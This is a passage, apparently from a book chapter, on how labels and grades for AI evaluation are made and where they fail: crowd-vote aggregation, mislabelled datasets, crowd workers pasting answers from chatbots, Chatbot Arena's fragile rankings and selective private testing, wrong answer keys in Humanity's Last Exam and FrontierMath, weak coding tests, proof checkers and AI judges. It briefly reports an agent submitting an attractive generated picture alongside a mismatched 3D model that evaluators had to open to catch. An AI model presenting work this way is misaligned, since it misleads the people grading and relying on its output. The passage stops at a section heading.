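A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each worker's error rates and the true labels together, using nothing but the answers. For yes/no questions it works like this:

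1. Give each item a provisional probability of yes, equal to the share of its workers who said yes.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and use them to calculate each worker's sensitivity s and specificity c. An item with a probability of two-thirds counts as two-thirds of a yes and one-third of a no. The average probability over all items gives p, the overall share of yes.
3. Recalculate each item's probability from p and the workers' new error rates.
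4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 starts from the odds of yes, p/(1 − p). Each yes vote multiplies these odds by s/(1 − c), and each no vote multiplies them by (1 − s)/c, where s and c are the values for the worker who cast the vote.

Suppose one worker labels an item yes and two label it no. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The majority label is no. But if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9 and each no vote multiplies them by two-thirds, so the odds of yes are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Six of the weaker workers would have to vote no against the better one to make no the more likely answer. If only 10% of all items are a yes, the original three votes give yes a probability of 0.31.

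The method can identify the better worker from how often each pair agrees. If yes and no are equally common, the better worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. Assuming that all three workers do better than chance and err equally often on both kinds of item, no other set of accuracies would produce those figures.

The method assumes that every item has one true answer, that a worker's error rates are the same on easy and hard items, and that workers err independently once we know the true answer. Failures of the independence assumption are the most dangerous. Suppose the two weaker workers secretly paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, so they always agree. After a few rounds, the method estimates that they never make mistakes and that the better worker is right only 58% of the time,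 and it gives the item in the example a zero probability of yes. Because the two no votes represent only one opinion, the correct probability is 86%.

A developer would detect workers copying from the same chatbot by including test items with known answers and checking whether the workers got the same ones wrong. Two independent workers who are each 60% accurate should both be wrong on about 16% of items, but two who copy a chatbot with that accuracy will both be wrong on 40%.

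### Errors in famous test sets

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten datasets long used to compare models. Their software flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the flagged items, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. On average, the workers rejected about half the labels they checked.

The resulting error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, which for years was the standard test of image recognition, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. Nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged, so the true rates could be higher. But the corrections came from another crowd, and Northcutt and colleagues found some that were wrong even though all five workers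 agreed on them.

Correcting the labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not change the models' rankings. But on the mislabelled items, larger models tended to give the wrong label more often than smaller ones, and the corrected label less often. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, much as ARC's human simulator would. If a test contained enough of these mistakes, developers would pick the wrong model.

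These datasets are old, and tests of today's strongest models depend more on expert graders. But the study is still a good reason to have a second group check a sample of the labels before comparing models whose scores differ by a point or two.

### When the crowd asks a chatbot

In June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether crowd workers hired to summarise medical texts would do the work themselves. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries of the same texts from summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier attributed 21 to an AI model at its ordinary threshold and 15 at a much stricter one, which gives the study's widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records support the result, because the classifier judged all five summaries that workers had typed without any pasting to be human.

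This was a small sample, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how common the practice is overall. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly to 712,930 studies and tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

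About 68% of these workers had used AI at least once. They had made more than 1,700 submissions each on average, which makes that figure less alarming. The heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see the other chatbots that most of the workers also used, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably ask it for help more often than the average worker. Prolific has a better reputation than some of its competitors. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a separate study that found very few automated respondents on most platforms but flagged 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk. The low quality of the flagged answers suggested older scripts more than AI.

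The difference between 1% and 40% chatbot use matters greatly for labelling because it determines whether a vote among several workers still contains several opinions. Suppose five people label each item, and each independently consults the same chatbot with a fixed probability. The chatbot supplies at least three of the five answers on about 32% of items if that probability is 40%, but on only about one item in 100,000 if it is 1%. A developer should therefore worry most about tedious writing tasks and about a few prolific workers who each label thousands of items.

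The way researchers pay does little to discourage workers from using AI. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. They also paid for all 60 decided cases in which the visible instructions explicitly banned AI. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers.

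People who run these jobs know about the problem but are often unsure what to do about it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written text, usually from its style or from suspiciously fast work. Most of the 44 had expected it and taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks, but 13 took no action against the workers involved. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

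If the chatbot is more accurate than the workers, their cheating might improve the labels. But the developer would still be paying five people for one chatbot's opinion, which it could have got much more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. The developer would also be misled about the evidence, and could end up checking an AI model against its own output instead of human judgment.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

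If labellers disagree about whether a photograph shows a cheetah, somebody is probably wrong, but perhaps nobody is wrong if they disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Northcutt and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement when they had workers check dataset labels. Workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but a majority preferred the suggested alternative in only 1,428 cases. A majority thought both labels applied in 597 cases and neither in 293, and there was no majority in the other 598. Workers also rejected 725 of the positive or negative labels on 25,000 film reviews, but agreed on the opposite label for only 173. Many of the other 552 reviews were presumably mixed, and calling their labels "errors" suggests that a right answer existed.

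A developer can separate carelessness from real differences of opinion by asking the same people again later. Suppose each worker has a settled view of an item but gives the opposite answer by accident with probability ε. Two answers from the same worker will then differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). If workers contradict themselves 18% of the time, ε is 10%. When a share y of workers says yes, the usual correction for a fallible authority, with s and c both equal to 1 − ε, gives the share who really hold that view:

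**v = (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε)**

If labellers answer wrongly by accident 10% of the time and 34% call a joke offensive, about 30% really think it is. If only 10% call it offensive, slips alone would explain all of those answers. The two rounds of labelling must be far enough apart for people to forget their first answers.

A majority vote discards the judgments of the 30%. Dawid and Skene's method can reduce their influence even further, because it was designed for questions with one true answer and counts consistent disagreement with the majority as error. If the same people keep seeing offence where others don't, perhaps because the jokes are about them, the method will rate them as inaccurate and give their votes less weight on every other item too.

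The alternative is to keep the spread of answers and record the joke as "30% offensive". A model trained on this label can learn that people disagree, whereas one trained on the majority's answer learns that the joke is fine. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 by collecting about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Image classifiers trained on the full spread did better on unfamiliar images than those trained on single labels.

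When the question is one of judgment, it seems better to keep the full spread of labellers' answers, because anyone can work out the majority from it later, while recording only the majority loses the spread. The main argument for forcing one answer is that somebody eventually has to act. A website, for example, must either delete a joke or leave it up. But the site can choose its threshold when it makes that decision. A children's site might remove anything that 20% of people find offensive, while a comedy forum might wait for 80%.

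The drawback is cost, because the developer must pay many workers to measure a split precisely. With five workers, the standard error on a 60:40 split is 22 percentage points, so the developer can barely distinguish it from 80:20. With 100 workers, the standard error falls to 5 points. The result also depends on whom the developer hires, since workers from a different country or age group might give a different spread.

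AI-written answers are especially harmful here. Several researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues complained that such answers were more alike and reflected fewer points of view. In about 55% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the AI helped with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-known crowd in AI doesn't get paid. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now simply Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. On Arena's scale, a model with score R₁ should beat one with score R₂ with probability

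**1 / [1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)]**

In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. The formula implies that voters would prefer Carbon over Muse Wonder about 52% of the time. Seventh and tenth place were two points apart, which implies that voters would prefer the higher-ranked model 50.3% of the time. Being reasonably sure which of two such models people prefer would take around 120,000 direct votes between them, so a one-place difference in the ranking is often not meaningful.

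A vote is a reliable record of which answer the voter preferred, but that answer may be false. An answer's appearance also affects votes. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced rankings that adjust for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024).

The small gaps also make the ranking fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which models ranked highest. It cites other work in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Attackers could rig votes because they could often tell which model had written an answer. The removal result is less worrying than the rigging, because swapping two nearly tied models barely changes their scores.

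### The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also rise in the ranking without manipulating votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of the site's contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image understanding. After the 27 private tests, Meta made one model public, which ranked second, according to the paper's conference abstract.

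Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. The standard error of a score based on n votes is roughly 350/√n points, or about 11 points for 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 such scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. In November 2026, 22 points would have moved the model in joint 18th place up to fourth.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

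LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error, but a company that publishes its best result benefits from this random variation. LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The rough formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so the two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than the tone of their exchange suggests.

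LMArena had a better case against the study's simulation, which produced much larger gains. The size of those gains depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also describes the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

The harder disagreement is about versions that really differ. LMArena argued that it is good to help a company find the version people like best, and that any large gain has to come from a better model. New votes will not remove that gain, because voters do prefer the chosen version, but they may prefer it for its cheerful tone or tidy formatting. A company that tries 27 versions will find the one that best suits Arena's voters, which need not be the most accurate or useful one, and a competitor that enters only one version cannot select in this way.

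Private tests also give companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge rather than human votes. The objection is fair, and the experiment shows only that such data can help on questions of the same type.

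Both sides had interests in the outcome. Several of the study's contributors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to LMArena. LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several fixes. In July 2025 the site strengthened its filters against repeated requests and questions that try to make a model reveal its name. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it started counting votes from a new format, correcting for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the one the voter had been talking to.

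Since September 2025 Arena has also marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. This corrects for a lucky early score if the new votes outweigh the old ones. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, it will still be about 8 points too high. Using only the votes cast after release would remove the whole error.

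But Arena has not adopted the central recommendation of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every private score. Its policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions before release. Arena shares the results with the company privately and then removes the model.

Arena now has more reason to keep those companies happy. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its revenue reached a rate of $100 million a year by June. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The developers it ranks are among its customers, as the factories were for Gujarat's auditors. But Arena's verdicts come from visitors whom the developers don't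 pay, and it publishes its ranking code and some of its data. If it won't publish every private score, it could at least print the number of versions a company tested next to the score of the one it released, so that readers could see whether a model earned its rank on the company's only attempt or its twenty-seventh.

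## Expert graders and answer keys in tests of AI

Arena's visitors vote for the answer they prefer. Developers who want to know whether an answer is right, or whether a model's work is good enough to use, usually hire specialists to either write an answer key before the test or mark the model's work afterwards.

### Wrong answers in the key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of about 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then had experts, helped by its software, check the text-only questions in those two subjects. According to the summary in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), they found that 29% (± 3.7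 percentage points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

This doesn't mean that 29% of the whole exam is wrong, since the largest subject is mathematics. An answer can also conflict with a published paper and still be correct. One disputed question concerned what snakeflies eat. A commenter in the online discussion argued that nobody could have recorded snakeflies eating the species in question, because no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand. According to an encyclopedia cited in the discussion, people introduced snakeflies to the country, but they never became established.

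The exam's organizers revised their paper and ran their own check, which found an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, the rate rose from 18% to 25% when they counted expert disagreement differently. The counting rule can matter this much even if the experts are good, because one reviewer's mistake is enough to mark a correct answer as wrong if any objection counts, but not if a majority must object.

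The exam had so many errors partly because its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also blames the incentives. The organizers accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong keys, and the models fail all 40 but only one in eight of the others. The exam will then contain 40 bad questions and 120 good ones, raising the error rate from 4% to 25%.

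Errors in an answer key also limit how high a test-taker can score by answering correctly. If 18% of the key's answers are wrong, a chemist who got every question right would score about 82%, and a model that scored 90% would have to be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

Answer keys in mathematics can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group, with answers that a computer can compare with the model's. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a new version in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The error rate was similar in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems)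 and the other tiers (128 of 300).

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that all scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same. That is what one would expect if the errors affected every model equally. If a third of the answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 60%, and one that can solve 45% scores 30%. The order is right, but both models look much weaker than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 30.

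Some errors in a test affect certain models more than others. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the software that graded one of the hardest problems and another in the wording of a second problem. It regraded old answers to the first and reran the second on every model that had scored above 10%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model versions that got credit for the first problem, two of which also solved the second. Each problem was worth about two points, so those two gained about four points each, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models in a ranking.

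FrontierMath's funding also raises a question of capture. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 withheld from OpenAI. Its higher score on the withheld problems (25%, against 11% on the others) is some reassurance, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage from OpenAI's access.

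### How often professionals agree

Legal memos and slide presentations can be good in many different ways, so graders can't use an answer key. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations turn their own work into 1,320 tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

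The graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader, an AI model, agreed with them 65.7% of the time. These figures include partial credit. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

**1 − |H₁ − H₂|**

Two graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would score 56%, so 70.8% is less impressive than it sounds. If we ignore ties and assume that every comparison has a right answer and that graders err independently, 70.8% agreement implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92% of the time. But many comparisons probably have no right answer, because the graders also considered style, layout and relevance, and two good accountants may want different things from a spreadsheet.

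The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who preferred one company could have used such clues to favour its model.

To see what disagreement does to a ranking, let p be the share of comparisons a model wins, n the number of tasks, m the number of graders for each piece of work and ρ the correlation between two graders' verdicts. The standard error of the model's win rate is then

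**√{p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/n}**

For a model that wins about half its comparisons, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a ρ of about 0.42 if we again ignore ties. With 220 tasks, the standard error is 3.4 points with one grader, 2.6 points with three and 2.2 points with an unlimited number. Hiring more graders soon stops helping, because the score still depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. With three graders, two models would need to be about seven points apart for us to be reasonably sure which one is better, or somewhat less because they attempt the same tasks. (Patwardhan and colleagues also had each model try each task three times, which reduces the error further.)

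At GDPval's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Many newer figures come from a variant called GDPval-AA, whose scores are ratings like Arena's instead of win rates against professionals. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 led the second version of GDPval-AA with 1861 points, more than 100 ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Those ratings don't show how either model would do against the original human experts.

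### Would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set a stricter test. They bought freelancers' finished work on 240 projects, including animations, floor plans and product designs, along with the client's instructions and the freelancer's starting files for each. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The agent passes if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned job.

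The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They told evaluators to allow the agent the same minor flaws as the freelancer. This makes the standard closer to a real client's, but leaves more to the evaluator's judgment.

Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. That is weak evidence of reliability, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. When evaluators instead compared two AI agents' work, they chose among three verdicts and agreed only 56.9% of the time. They directly contradicted each other in just 5.9% of cases.

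Besides measuring agreement, Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every pass and 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no wrongly failed work among the 50, and from this they calculated with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of failing grades were wrong. That limit is loose for a test with so few passes. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects, and if 5.8% of its failing grades had been wrong, its true pass rate would have been about 8%. The real error rate was probably much smaller, since many of the failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

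Scores have since risen quickly:

| Date | Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise by July came from better tools and larger budgets. The agents got up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project, and the other two $50.

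Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error for these scores, but one is easy to estimate. With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% has a margin of about six points either way, and its lead over the models at 21% is far too large to be due to chance. The data don't settle whether Opus 4.8, ranked second with 20 projects passed, is better than GPT-5.5, ranked third with 15. Even if Opus 4.8 passed every project that GPT-5.5 did and five more, two equally good models that differed on five projects would have all five favor the same model one time in 16.

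The evaluators' job is also getting harder. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and submitted it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. Evaluators had to open the 3D model to catch the mismatch. At launch, they spent 11 minutes on an average project. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

What a high score means depends on the standard the graders use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own workplace and graded the results with a rubric based on the standards for staff. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both results can be true,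 because a manager might still send back a report that earns two-thirds of the marks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and self-contained, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

### Two gold medals

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI model had solved five of that year's problems and earned 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

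The Olympiad's coordinators, the mathematicians who settle the students' marks, graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its proofs independently and then agree on a final score.

The coordinators were the better authority because Google DeepMind hadn't chosen them, they had just marked hundreds of attempts at the same problems, and they had the official marking scheme, which was not public. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without that scheme, since losing a single point would have turned gold into silver. He worked for OpenAI's competitor, but his arithmetic was right. If a strict marker had an independent 5% chance of deducting a point from each of the five proofs, the gold would become silver about 23% of the time.

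OpenAI's former medallists could tell whether a proof worked, and OpenAI published the proofs so that anyone could check them. Apparently no one has found a serious error. So there is little reason to doubt that the model solved the five problems, though it is somewhat less certain that official markers would have given it all 35 points. The graders' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because they finalized the scores only after reaching a consensus.

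Neither group could certify how the models had produced the proofs, so the public had to trust both companies equally on that point. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organizers could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped.

### Tests and the people they stand in for

Programmers write automatic tests to check that code works, so AI developers often use these tests as graders. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real changes to software projects. A model writes its own version of each change (a patch) and passes if the project's tests pass.

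OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of a coding benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others pass incomplete code because they barely check the requested feature. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a review by experienced engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249. Both reviews covered only tasks that software had already flagged, so other tasks may also be broken.

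The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed unstated requirements. OpenAI had earlier recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for another faulty test, but withdrew the recommendation.

Even sound tests cover less than a project's maintainers consider when deciding which changes to accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 real tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of the patches they examined ready to use. They found missing tests, poor formatting and messy code.

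That study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

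To measure that inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%.

This correction is sensible, but it rests on only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted score anywhere from 62% down to 42%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the AI models, which had one attempt, while the human patches had already been through rounds of feedback. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

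The tests were much more reliable when they failed a patch. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem. A developer can therefore use tests to discard bad code and save the maintainers' time for the patches that pass.

Maintainers make mistakes too, and some take time to appear. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 AI-written changes and 5,044 human-written ones that the same popular projects had accepted over the same period. The AI-written changes had 1.62 times the odds of later needing a fix. If 10% of the human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the AI changes would. A maintainer's approval is a better label than a passed test, but checking after a few months whether the change needed a fix gives a better label still.

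### Proof checkers

A third company, Harmonic, submitted its solutions to the same five Olympiad problems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI model writes the statement and every step of the proof in this language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no marking scheme or panel of medallists, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive it sounds.

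The largest test of this approach so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread across hundreds of articles, so hardly anyone could check it all. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

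In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff produced it in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The referees who had approved those articles did fairly well, since the theorem was true even though they had accepted many imperfect steps. Specialists reading a proof tend to check whether the idea works and overlook slips that another specialist could repair.

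Checking a proof by formalizing it used to take years of skilled work, so mathematicians relied on referees. That is changing quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the theorem means. If somebody defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the infinite families, the classification would be true by definition, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. A more common mistake is to include assumptions that can't all hold at once, which makes any conclusion provable. Lean also lets users add their own axioms or leave a step unproved, so a reader should have it list everything the final proof relies on.

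A reader must still check the definitions of each family and of all 26 sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, but this is far less work than reading 15,000 pages. Several people should read those definitions independently, preferably including some who had no part in the project. The kernel could have a bug too, but other people can write their own checkers and run the same proof through them.

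A computer can verify a proof of a theorem that nobody cares about. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath*, accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, but a human editorial board decides which ones are interesting enough to include. Most of the work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how to formally define, for example, a good bathroom design.

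## AI models as judges

A language model can attempt tasks that a proof checker can't do, such as assessing a legal memo or deciding whether a minister has resigned. It can answer within seconds and has no financial stake in the answer. AI developers therefore use models to grade other models' work, and several companies have tested them as authorities for prediction markets. UMA's bot for suggesting answers costs about half a cent per question, according to Kota.

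### Turning a model into a judge

Whoever sets up an AI judge writes a prompt that states what to decide, supplies the evidence and specifies the answer format. In Kota's tests on prediction markets, the prompt contained the question, its resolution rule, the resolution date and up to ten search results. The model had to return Yes or No, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasoning.

For graded work, the prompt usually includes a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had a model mark answers to German law exams on ten criteria worth 100 points in total. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked the judge about one requirement at a time and accepted only yes or no. A judge can also pick the better of two answers, which needs no fixed scale but doesn't show whether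 either answer is good.

Small choices in how an AI judge is set up can change its verdicts. When Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt on records of AI agents' coding work, one small model's accuracy rose by 11.8 points and a stronger model's fell by 9.2, though the test covered only about 170 items. Putting four or five requirements into one request saved money but made every model they tried less accurate on the coding records, often by ten points or more.

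A model's answers also vary from run to run, so developers often ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This helps only on questions the model gets right more often than not, because repetition reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. That may be why Peng and colleagues found little benefit beyond three to five runs.

### Matching disputed outcomes

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web search on 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and Polymarket had since resolved. They ran each model three times per question and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official outcome on 232 questions (89.6%), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. A search version of GPT-4o matched only 185.

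When outcomes are disputed, we can't tell from the match rate whether DeepSeek corrected the voters' errors or copied them. Suppose 10% of the official outcomes were wrong. If DeepSeek disagreed with all of those, it was right on more than 99% of the questions. If it agreed with all of them, perhaps because the model and the voters had relied on the same misleading articles, it was right on only about 80%.

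It is also unclear how many of these outcomes came from a vote of UMA's token holders. Wen and colleagues included any resolved market with at least one dispute, and they describe the typical history as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". On Polymarket, a first dispute only triggers a new proposal, so a market with that history would have settled without a vote because nobody disputed the second proposal. Some of the 259 questions may therefore have been fairly easy.

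The models may also have seen the official results while searching. The prompt told them to use only information from before the decision, but the paper describes nothing that would have stopped a search from returning the result. It also doesn't report how many questions resolved to No, so we can't tell how well a judge that always answered No would have done. The most informative next step would be for people to examine DeepSeek's 27 mismatches without knowing which answer was official.

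### Three models and 1,189 Kalshi questions

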